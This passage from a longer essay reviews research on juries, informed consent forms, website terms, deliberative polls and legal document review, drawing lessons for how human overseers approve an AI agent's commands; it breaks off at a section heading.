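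Heuer and Penrod's second experiment covered 160 trials in 33 American states. Jurors took proportionally more notes on the defence case than on the prosecution case, although the defence presents its case last. This is some evidence against the idea that people inevitably stop paying attention during a long compulsory review, but note-taking is only a rough measure of attention. *Trial Complexity* (Heuer and Penrod, 1994) also reports no clear increase in disagreement between judges and juries when there was more information. If large amounts of evidence confused jurors much more than judges, disagreement should have increased. The result does not rule out that both made more mistakes.

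Most jurors asked few questions, and juries in the Wisconsin trials that allowed them asked 2.7 on average. Heuer and Penrod (1996), in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*, conclude from both experiments that questions eased jurors' doubts and helped them understand the issues, but did not help get to the truth. In an English survey, two-thirds of jurors had wanted to ask a question, but only half of those felt able to. An overseer who can ask an AI agent what a command does may be similarly reluctant to ask, or may feel reassured by an answer that contains nothing new.

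### Evidence first or votes first

Discussion can correct some misunderstandings. Diamond, Murphy and Rose analysed recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, all of which had written instructions (*The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, 2012). The jurors' statements about the law were accurate 79 per cent of the time, and other jurors corrected about half of the mistakes. In an earlier study of mock juries without written instructions, about half of such statements were wrong, and jurors corrected only 12 per cent of the mistakes. The cases and methods differed too much to attribute the whole difference to the written copies, but jurors who have the text can use it to check who is right.

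In 1983 Hastie, Steven Penrod and Pennington distinguished evidence-driven juries, which go through the evidence before voting, from verdict-driven juries, which vote early and then argue for the competing verdicts. An evidence-driven discussion resembles an exhaustive review by a group. *Diverging Decisions* cites a 1998 study in which verdict-driven juries deadlocked more often.

The juries chose these styles themselves, so the difference in deadlocks is only a correlation. Jurors who already disagree strongly may vote at once to find out where everyone stands, and the same disagreement may later prevent a verdict. Deadlock is also not always a failure, since the evidence may be too weak for everyone to agree. The law firm Proskauer's *The Journey vs the Destination* suggests that lawyers ask for an instruction to discuss the evidence before voting. To find out whether this improves verdicts,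 researchers would have to give the instruction to randomly chosen juries, preferably in mock trials with a correct legal answer.

People who review evidence in stages may neglect what they reviewed earlier. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* describes research on jurors who discussed a case before the trial had finished. In their final deliberations, they concentrated on evidence they had heard since that discussion, as if the rest had "already been covered". Overseers who approve an agent's work in batches could likewise neglect an early action that becomes suspicious only after a later one.

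A juror who votes aloud early on has committed to a position in front of other people. Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to defend such positions, so the juror may hold on to a first answer for too long. Cognitive forcing methods also make an overseer answer first, before seeing the AI's advice, but the overseer can record that answer privately. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment had the opposite problem to the jurors and gave up their first answers too easily.

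## Trials of consent forms and compulsory disclosure

Researchers must obtain informed consent before a patient joins a medical trial. They have to disclose everything material to the decision, which usually means anything a reasonable person would want to know, such as the trial's purpose, its risks and the alternatives. Unlike jurors, who have to sit through the judge's instructions, patients can sign the consent form without reading it.

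*Interactive Informed Consent* describes a study in an emergency department where 1,312 people agreed to take a survey about violence between partners. Only about half read the two-page consent form at all, and most of those spent less than a minute on it. A research assistant had already described the survey aloud, so some people may have thought they knew enough.

### What people understand after signing

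Researchers test understanding with questionnaires or interviews, and people usually have to answer from memory. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled the results of 103 studies.

| What participants had to know | Share who knew it |
|---|---|
| They could leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
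| The trial's purpose | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo (dummy treatment) was for | 53.3% |
| Chance would decide who got which treatment (randomisation) | 52.1% |

These shares had not risen in 30 years. Patients may find randomisation harder to understand than the right to withdraw because they expect doctors to choose the treatment that seems best, as doctors normally do. More disclosure does not seem to solve this. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review of 14 studies, in which people who received more information were more aware that they could refuse or withdraw, but did not understand randomisation better. The review also suggested that there is a best amount of detail about side effects, beyond which patients feel overburdened.

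The trials behind these averages had widely different results. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies, in which the share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10 to 96 per cent. The studies differed in their patients, their questions and the delay before the test, which was up to five years in one study. PLoS ONE published an update of the pooled figures in 2024 but retracted it the next year (*Retraction*, 2025).

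Recent studies show that people can know the facts and still miss their significance. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025) studied 80 men invited to join a prostate cancer trial. More than 80 per cent knew about randomisation, but fewer than half correctly answered questions about the trial's risks and unproven nature. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), people answered about 90 per cent of factual questions correctly, but only about 35 per cent correctly answered the one question that required an inference. Jurors had similar trouble applying rules they could repeat.

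People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In one study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska review, 51 per cent of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 per cent scored high on a test. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study in Romania, also found a gap between what people thought they understood and what they actually understood.

Most of these studies questioned people only after disclosure, so they cannot show how much people learned from the form. Some patients would have guessed that they could leave a trial even if nobody had told them.

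### A third of the words

If people miss important facts because forms are too long, shorter forms should help. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test of this idea, conducted within START, a trial of whether people with HIV should begin drug treatment immediately or wait. The researchers randomly assigned 154 clinics to use either the standard 5,927-word form or a concise 1,821-word one, then tested how well 4,229 people who had signed understood the information.

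The main test question was how the researchers would decide who began treatment early. Of the people given the standard form, 82.0 per cent knew that the choice would be random, compared with 80.2 per cent of those given the concise form. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the concise form was 0.75 percentage points ahead, with a margin of error from 3.7 points behind to 5.2 points ahead. The median score on the full test was 13 out of 16 in both groups.

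This result fits neither side of the dispute over exhaustive review well. Removing more than two-thirds of the text did not help people notice what remained, so length alone was not the obstacle. But the extra 4,100 words, which would take about 17 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, had no measurable benefit either. Fewer people found the concise form too long, at 11 per cent compared with 19 per cent for the standard form.

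The test probably missed some effects of length. It covered the main points of the trial, which both forms explained, so people could have scored well without knowing the finer details. Asian participants who received the concise form scored 1.2 points lower than those who received the longer one, but this was one of several subgroups and the difference may have been due to chance. Staff also explained the trial in person, which usually took an hour or more at nearly half of the clinics, and a good conversation could have made up for the faults of either form.

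The concise form was also not much easier to read. Sponsors and ethics committees resisted simpler wording, and the reading level fell only from US tenth grade to ninth grade.

### Plainer words

Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, changed the wording much more. They asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a trial of a drug to prevent strokes, and randomly gave each person one of three forms. The long form came from a real trial. The medium form used simpler words, shorter sentences, tables of risks and a timeline of visits. The short form followed a draft template from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Participants could not look back at the form while answering the questions.

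| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average test score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Knew that chance would decide the treatment | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Wanted more about the study's procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

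People who read the medium form scored highest. The short form was just as easy to read, so its readers probably scored lower because it left information out. The medium form differed from the long one in wording, layout and length, so the trial alone cannot show which of these mattered. Together with the START result, though, it suggests that wording and layout matter more than length. Nearly everyone felt well informed, including people given the long form, although more than two-thirds of that group could not identify the most common risk.

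This setting favored a better form, because timers on each page encouraged people to read, no staff were there to explain what the form left unclear, and nobody was ill. The benefit may be smaller in practice. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) lists 22 earlier comparisons of an altered form with an ordinary one. The altered form clearly improved understanding in 8 of the 15 comparisons in which people imagined joining a study, but in only 1 of the 7 that involved a real study. Real patients may learn most of what they know from staff, or may have more pressing concerns than the form.

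### Videos, conversations and teach-back

Nishimura and colleagues also compared better forms with other ways of improving consent.

| What researchers tried | Times tested | Times it clearly improved understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video or computer presentation | 16 | 5 |
| Altered form | 22 | 9 |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 1 |
| Other methods | 7 | 2 |

Many of these trials were small, so they may have missed a real improvement. The review estimates the average benefit of altered forms at 1.73 standard deviations, which would put the typical reader of an altered form above about 96 per cent of those with an ordinary one. This estimate is hard to believe, because most of the trials found gains of only a few percentage points.

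In a large recent trial, adding video to a consent form made little difference to understanding. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, randomly assigned 1,535 people considering a heart study to an 11-page text, either alone or with one of three videos lasting about 13 minutes. Among those who agreed to join, between 84 and 87 per cent of each group passed a short test of understanding. Since most people passed with the text alone, there was little room for improvement. *Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* (2026) reports a benefit among surgical patients, but the researchers assigned patients by the date of their operation, so other changes over time could have contributed.

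Conversation has worked better, although few trials have tested it. In one trial, 230 cancer patients were deciding whether to join a real study. Those who also received a phone call from a nurse answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the others.

A small Australian trial by John Simes and colleagues in 1986 came closest to testing a rule that doctors must tell patients everything. Doctors either told patients all the information about a cancer trial or chose what to tell them. The 57 patients scored 74 per cent for understanding with total disclosure and 62 per cent without it. Patients who were told everything were also less willing to join (65 against 88 per cent), according to *Strategies for Increasing Recruitment to Randomised Controlled Trials*, though the share who joined did not clearly differ. Full disclosure can therefore inform people when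 a doctor explains the material in person, which is much more demanding than handing over a form.

Even a conversation may leave misunderstandings that neither person notices. To find them, doctors can use teach-back, in which they explain something, ask the patient to explain it in their own words, correct any mistakes and check again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends opening with a remark such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that patients do not feel tested.

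Seely and colleagues found only a few preliminary trials of teach-back in surgical consent, all with favourable results. Evidence from other parts of medicine is mixed. In one heart-failure study, teach-back improved patients' knowledge at first, but the gain shrank over time and returns to hospital did not fall. A pooled analysis of teach-back at discharge found 45 per cent fewer returns within 30 days, but it relied on a few trials with a high risk of bias.

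Staff also use teach-back less than they think. In a study that Seely and colleagues cite, junior doctors believed they used it 60 per cent of the time but used it only 2.5 per cent of the time. After training, actual use rose to 53 per cent. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88 per cent of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, mostly by asking if they had any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, involving different staff, found no such confirmation in nearly 83 per cent.

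An organisation could use teach-back with overseers of AI by requiring them to state what a command will do before they approve it. Unlike cognitive forcing, this would check whether overseers have understood what they were shown. It would be hard to do for forty commands in a morning. Someone would also have to judge the answers, and while a doctor can tell when a patient has misunderstood an operation, an organisation may have nobody who understands the agent's command better than the overseer.

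### Text that people cannot avoid

Websites rarely have staff to explain their terms, so they depend on people reading them. In *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that applies psychology to policy, cites estimates that between less than 1 per cent and about 20 per cent of people open terms or privacy policies. In the surveys it cites, the share of people who say they read such documents ranges from 1 to 65 per cent.

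A website can instead show the text on the screen before the user can agree. Steinfeld (2016), in *I agree to the terms and conditions*, used eye tracking to test whether this increases reading. When the privacy policy appeared by default, participants read it fairly carefully. When they had to click a link to see it, most agreed without opening it. This is good evidence that showing people the text can increase reading, but being in a laboratory with their eyes tracked may also have encouraged participants to read.

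In an experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A button let the students join without opening the privacy policy, and 74 per cent used it. Everyone was shown the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly all missed a clause that required them to give up their first-born child.

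The researchers later repeated the experiment with older adults. York University's news site YFile reports that 77.6 per cent used the quick button to agree to the privacy policy and that 83.4 per cent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another body part. Most had probably not read as far as that clause, though a few may have noticed it and assumed that no court would enforce it.

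*Designing for understanding*, a 2026 eye-tracking study, compared policies presented as continuous text with policies split into sections that opened on a click, with and without short previews. The layouts changed where people looked and how they moved through the text, but did not consistently improve comprehension, which was closely linked to sustained attention. If the same is true of approval prompts, showing every command will help mainly when overseers already have a reason to read.

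### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such failures are typical. In the paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that compulsory disclosure rarely works in any of the many fields that use it, from mortgages to medicine. It requires lawmakers to choose the right information, companies and doctors to present it clearly, and the people who receive it to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision, all of which are difficult to do well.

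Ben-Shahar and Schneider think better writing would not solve the problem, because complicated choices need long explanations and a simple summary leaves out things that matter. People also have limited time for disclosures. A person might manage to read one privacy policy, but not the policy of every website they visit. Lawmakers keep adding requirements because each one looks like a small burden and nobody is responsible for the total. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think disclosure can do harm by replacing rules that would protect people directly and by giving companies a defence when something goes wrong. Green makes a similar complaint about human oversight of algorithms.

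Other legal scholars have questioned the scope of this argument. Richard Craswell replied in 2013 that a disclosure can succeed even if few people understand it, because a company may improve its product to avoid publishing an embarrassing fact. The standard example is Los Angeles, which made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. An early study credited the grades with reducing food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the evidence in 2019 and attributed the apparent benefit to an earlier salmonella outbreak that had distorted the comparison.

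A related reply is that a few careful readers can protect everyone, because companies do not want to lose them. This works only if enough customers read the terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

Ryan Bubb, reviewing the book in 2015, objected that a long list of failures does not justify a general verdict, because some disclosures help and the best design is still an open question. The consent trials support his objection, since a well-designed form helped people understand. They also support part of the book's critique, since most of the standard text in START made no measurable difference.

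Disclosure also has purposes that comprehension tests do not measure. Patients have a right to know what will happen to their bodies, whether or not the information changes their decision. Grady and colleagues point out that a form is a lasting record, which participants can consult later or show to someone for advice. A full log of an AI agent's actions could likewise help an investigator after an accident, or make developers more careful, even if the overseer barely looked at it. These are good reasons to keep the log, but not to make the overseer read all of it before approving each action.

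### Key information first

American regulators have tried to keep full disclosure while directing readers to the most important parts. The 1979 Belmont Report on research ethics, quoted in *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information*, called the way researchers convey information "as important as the information itself". A federal rule announced in 2017 requires consent forms to begin with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information". According to *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov*, the rule applies to federally regulated trials that began on or after 21 January 2019, and the FDA has proposed a matching rule for the research it regulates.

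The rule does not list which information counts as key. The US Department of Health and Human Services and the FDA published *Draft Guidance* in March 2024 and reissued it with small changes in February 2025. *Draft Guidance* recommends a key information section of no more than a few pages, with the main risks on the first page if possible. The section can omit some required items, but they must still appear later in the form.

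There is little evidence on whether this helps. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* described the rule's effect on comprehension as unknown in 2022. *Qualitative assessment of proposed visual key information pages for informed consent* tried out illustrated versions in 2024, ahead of a planned randomised trial. The short form in the experiment by Emanuel and colleagues followed the government's template, but participants read it instead of the full form. The experiment therefore shows that the summary is a poor substitute for a well-written form of medium length, but not whether it works as an introduction to a longer one.

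Emanuel and colleagues also cite a finding that people who receive a summary with a standard form routinely ignore the form. If so, the person who chooses the key information largely decides what the reader learns, even though the law still requires full disclosure.

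## Deliberative polls and the effect of balanced briefing

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Participants can hardly avoid the briefing, unlike patients, who can sign a consent form without reading it. These polls provide the strongest evidence that hearing a wide range of arguments changes people's considered judgments.

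A typical poll has five steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey their opinions before showing them any material.
2. They prepare a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee of people with different views checks it for accuracy and balance.
3. The participants meet, usually for a weekend, and discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups. A trained moderator tries to cover every argument in the briefing without revealing a view.
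4. Each group agrees on questions to ask a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. The participants answer the original survey again, in confidence.

Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without a briefing or discussion. Unlike jurors, the participants do not have to reach a verdict, so nobody needs to commit to a position in front of the others.

*Deliberative Distortions?* describes the ideal discussion as one in which people make and answer every argument and everyone weighs them all. The paper calls this ideal unattainable, but supporters of exhaustive review hope an overseer will do something close to it alone.

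### America in One Room

The best-known recent poll took place in Dallas in September 2019, when 526 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). A control group of 844 answered the same surveys as the participants at about the same times.

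The researchers focused on 26 proposals that had sharply divided Republicans and Democrats before the weekend. The parties moved closer together on 22 of them, and the researchers counted 19 of these changes as significant. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protections for immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
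| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Opinions in the control group hardly changed, so political news is unlikely to explain these shifts. But participants did not become more moderate on every issue. For example, the share of Democrats who opposed admitting fewer refugees rose from 58 to 75 per cent. On some proposals, such as repealing the estate tax, neither Democrats nor Republicans changed their views much.

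The participants also came to like their opponents more. On a "feeling thermometer", each party's rating of the other rose by 13 or 14 points from about 20. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told Stanford News (2021) that people "began to see one another as human beings" and that people's attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect others personally. If Diamond is right, a written briefing with the same arguments would have changed fewer minds.

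Fishkin and colleagues mention later surveys in which some of the changes had faded, and PolicyEd (2022), which produces teaching materials about public policy, says that people eventually returned to their old views. The weekend seems to have had a more lasting effect on behaviour. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) found that participants still differed from the control group in voting and political engagement about a year later.

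What people learn may also last longer than their new opinions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* describes an event on the single European currency, after which participants knew more about the arguments on both sides. They still had this knowledge three months later.

### What a briefing does without a discussion

A deliberative poll combines reading, discussion, expert answers and time with strangers. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) varied the order of topics in a 2002 poll around New Haven, Connecticut, to find out how much the formal sessions contribute. The topics were how much passenger service the local airport should offer and whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses.

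The organisers sent participants a briefing on both topics before the weekend. Half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed tax sharing in the first session and the airport in the second, while the others did the reverse. Everyone answered the survey before the weekend, after the first session and at the end. The researchers scored opinions on tax sharing from −1 (strongly for local control) to 1 (strongly for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing).

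| | Before | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, groups that discussed tax sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Opinion, groups that discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Correct answers on tax sharing, groups that discussed it first | 24% | 64% | 67% |
| Correct answers on tax sharing, groups that discussed the airport first | 27% | 34% | 52% |

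The groups that discussed the airport first had received the same briefing on tax sharing as the other groups. After that session, their average opinion on tax sharing had barely changed and they had learned little about it, though only two questions measured their knowledge. Their average opinion changed only after they discussed tax sharing themselves.

This is good evidence that sending people a balanced briefing can have almost no effect. Many participants may not have read it, just as many people don't read consent forms. Each session also combined group discussion with questions to experts, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

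Opinions on the airport moved less, and the difference between the two sets of groups could easily be due to chance. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion but mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation has less effect on well-known issues, because people have already heard the arguments or have firm opinions. With only two topics, the experiment can't confirm this, but people plausibly gain less from reviewing familiar considerations.

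For *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020), Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues surveyed 2,001 adults in Tanzania about what the country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. To make sure that people saw the briefing, the researchers showed a balanced video of about thirty minutes to 702 of the adults, chosen at random. They also invited 401 of the viewers, again at random, to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group's answers in a later phone survey differed from those of people in areas where nobody saw the video.

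| | Video only | Video and invitation to the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for paying gas revenue directly to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |

The video taught people something but did not noticeably change their opinions. The estimates are precise enough to rule out effects on opinions about exports or direct payments as large as those of the full poll. Many economists would have advised saving the revenue, but people wanted to spend it from the start, and even the full poll did not persuade them to save it.

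Sandefur and colleagues attribute the changes to deliberation, not information. The experiment does not establish this, because people at the poll also heard experts answer questions over two days, which gave them much more information than a half-hour video could. A better test would add a third group that attended two days of expert presentations without discussion.

### Why the information stage can matter most

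Research on citizens' juries seems to contradict these results. A citizens' jury is a small group who question witnesses about a public issue and then try to agree on recommendations. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) examines a jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The 12 jurors met over four days, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of such projects. Their attitudes changed more in the information stage than in the formal discussion that followed.

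The information stage was three times as long as the discussion, which might explain the difference. Goodin and Niemeyer reject this explanation because opinions did not change in proportion to the time spent. A later study by Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, supports them. It followed 47 people on three Scottish juries about wind farms. The juries spent one day hearing evidence and another, two or three weeks later, discussing it. Average support for wind power, on a scale from −12 to 12, fell by 3.1 points on the first day and 0.8 on the second.

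Information came first in all four juries, so it had the advantage of reaching jurors before they had thought much about the issue. More importantly, jurors did much more than read during the information stage. They questioned witnesses, talked among themselves and knew they would later have to defend a position. Goodin and Niemeyer think this led jurors to argue the question out in their own heads, which they call "deliberation within". This explanation also fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that accountability works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion.

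Both lines of research can therefore be right, since a briefing may do little for people who receive it passively and a lot for people who expect to use it in a discussion. In a 2011 Irish study cited by Thompson and colleagues, people who only received the briefing pack changed their opinions less than people who also took part in the discussions. Nobody in these studies read the material expecting a discussion that never took place, which would be the most direct test of Goodin and Niemeyer's explanation.

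### Who attends and who chooses the arguments

Critics object that deliberative polls attract unusual people. In New Haven, only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed attended, and the organisers paid them $200 each. About a third had been to graduate school, compared with an eighth of the local population. Farrar and colleagues reply that participants resembled the people who stayed away in income, sex, race and voter registration. These similarities are only partly reassuring, because people who give up a weekend to discuss tax policy probably enjoy weighing arguments more than most.

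The objection is weaker in Tanzania, where 92 per cent of those invited came. The poll's effects were mostly similar for richer and poorer people, and for people with more and less political knowledge. People therefore do not seem to need to love debate for a poll to change their minds.

A second objection is that the organisers choose which arguments people hear. Fishkin replies that the advisory committee includes opposing views, the experts disagree with one another, and participants can raise their own arguments. In Dallas, more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But participants can't easily notice an argument that everyone has left out. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, another paper from Fishkin's group, accepts that researchers must keep questioning whether the conditions for deliberation are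 good.

Other participants could also distort the result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion pushes groups towards a more extreme version of what their members already think. Sandefur and colleagues tested for such influence by assigning participants and moderators to groups at random. Moderators' opinions had almost no effect on participants. The researchers also found no sign that people moved towards the initial views of their group, or of its men or richer members. However, these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable influence.

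### Is a changed opinion a better one?

The most serious objection to using deliberative polls as a model for oversight is that a changed opinion is not necessarily more accurate. An overseer who approves a harmful command after a long discussion has still made a mistake. In the Dallas poll, no answer key could show whether Republicans were right to change their minds about refugees, because the question depends partly on values.

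Fishkin and colleagues recommend deliberation for clarifying "the will of the people", which requires only that people have heard the competing arguments and reached their own conclusions. They note that some theorists instead defend deliberation by arguing that it leads to better answers.

Researchers have looked for other signs of improvement. They could compare opinions with expert advice, but experts disagree. In Tanzania, the poll increased support for exporting the gas, as most economists recommended. But this moved citizens further from the views of the Tanzanian officials, academics and other professionals whom Sandefur and colleagues also surveyed. That group was more interested in using the gas for cheap energy at home.

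Researchers can also measure whether people's preferences become more orderly. The four options for tax sharing in New Haven ran from full local control to compulsory sharing. A person's ranking is "single-peaked" if their preference falls steadily as options get further from their favourite in either direction. Someone who ranks local control first, compulsory sharing second and the voluntary options last does not fit this pattern. If everyone's rankings are single-peaked along the same order of options, majority voting cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

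Farrar and colleagues measured this as S, the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single order. For tax sharing, S rose from 0.52 to 0.80 over the poll, and most of the increase in each group came when the group discussed tax sharing. The participants had apparently come to see the options in a similar way, but they could still all have been wrong about what tax sharing would do.

Greater knowledge is better evidence of improvement. In New Haven, the share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 37 to 59 per cent. Knowing more should usually help, but Oskamp's judges did not become much more accurate as they learned more about their case.

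The Scottish juries also show that similar evidence can lead groups to very different conclusions. The jury in Aberfeldy, near an existing wind farm, began 3.9 points more favourable to wind power than the jury in Helensburgh, where a developer was planning a wind farm. Both followed the same programme and became less favourable, but Helensburgh's average fell further, widening the gap to 10.5 points. If an organisation relied on one such group to judge an AI system, another group could have given a different answer, even if both had carefully considered the whole briefing.

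### A weekend and a working day

Participants in Dallas had far more time for each question than most overseers do. Each of the five policy areas had at least one 90-minute group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts. That adds up to at least 15 hours, or about 19 minutes for each of the 47 proposals. A programmer who approves 200 commands a day from an AI agent would need more than 60 hours to spend that long on each one.

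Participants also had help that an overseer usually lacks. Moderators raised arguments the group had missed, and experts with opposing views answered questions. A programmer deciding whether to approve a command often has only the agent's explanation of why the command is necessary.

An organisation could instead use this kind of deliberation to set the rules for approval. Programmers, security specialists and customers could spend a day on a few questions, such as which files an agent may delete without permission and when a second person must check its work. The rules would apply to thousands of later actions, so the time spent on each question would be easier to justify. The organisation could plant faults to test whether the new rules worked better than the old ones.

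## Full review compared directly with selective review

Letting an AI agent take some actions without approval saves time, but overseers may miss faults they would have caught by checking everything. Lawyers and radiologists face a similar choice, and researchers have directly compared full and selective review in both fields.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which may have to search through millions of emails. Researchers judge such a search by its recall and precision. Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. If a collection contains 100 relevant documents and a team selects 80, of which 60 are relevant, its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent.

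People who search selectively can badly overestimate the share of relevant documents they have found. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied searches of about 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote requests, and paralegals who knew the case ran keyword searches until the lawyers believed they had at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents. The researchers then drew random samples from the documents not retrieved, and the lawyers judged these without knowing where they came from. Across 40 requests, the searches had found an average of at most 20 per cent of the relevant documents.

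Average precision was 79 per cent, so most of the documents the lawyers saw were useful, which may have reassured them. But they could not tell from those documents how many other useful ones the keywords had missed. The study shows the danger of a poor filter, but it does not show the benefit of full review, because nobody in it read the whole collection.

### Software that learns from reviewers

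Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared full review with better filters in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. They used results from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. They analysed one search by H5, a search firm, and four by the University of Waterloo. At Waterloo, people judged some documents, software learned from their judgments and ranked the rest, and people then worked down the ranking. Across the five searches, people reviewed an average of 1.9 per cent of the collection.

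For comparison, law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Grossman and Cormack used these judgments to estimate how well a manual review of the whole collection would have done.

| Subject of the request | Recall, full manual review | Recall, software-assisted | Precision, full manual review | Precision, software-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
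| "Prepay" transactions | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
| Football and gambling | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Average | 59.3% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 84.7% |

The software-assisted teams had much higher precision on four of the five requests. Their average recall was also higher, but the difference could be due to chance and came almost entirely from two requests.

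Manual precision was so low partly because relevant documents were rare. On the first request, the figures imply that the manual reviewers wrongly selected only about 4 per cent of the more than 830,000 irrelevant documents. Even at that low rate, a full review would have produced about 36,000 false alarms and found only about 1,900 relevant documents.

Grossman and Cormack were not neutral. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry, and they chose two of the eleven teams because those were the most likely to show that software-assisted review could beat full review. They adjusted their statistical tests for this choice, but the averages still describe unusually good teams. The study is therefore evidence that selective review can beat full review, but it doesn't show that it usually does.

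The correct answers were also open to dispute, because teams could appeal against the manual reviewers' judgments to a senior lawyer, who made the final decision. *On Some Selected Search Secrets* (2012), by OrcaTec, a firm in the same industry, complains that this "moved the target after the arrow had been shot". A successful appeal lowered the manual reviewer's score and raised the team's, while a reviewer whose decisions nobody appealed would have scored 100 per cent. The researcher William Webber found that a few individual reviewers still outperformed the best software-assisted teams on some requests. OrcaTec replies that these reviewers may have been lucky or had easier batches.

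Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed in manual review. They classed 4 per cent of the misses as debatable, 31 per cent as dependent on how the senior lawyer had defined the request, and 65 per cent as plain errors. For example, a reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction had rejected an email whose author planned to be "shredding 'till 11am".

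Grossman and Cormack made these classifications themselves. Their paper *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* also blames human error, but e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) cites other researchers who think relevance is inherently fuzzy. If those researchers are right, some apparent misses are differences of opinion, and more careful reading would not remove them.

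### An archivist compared with himself

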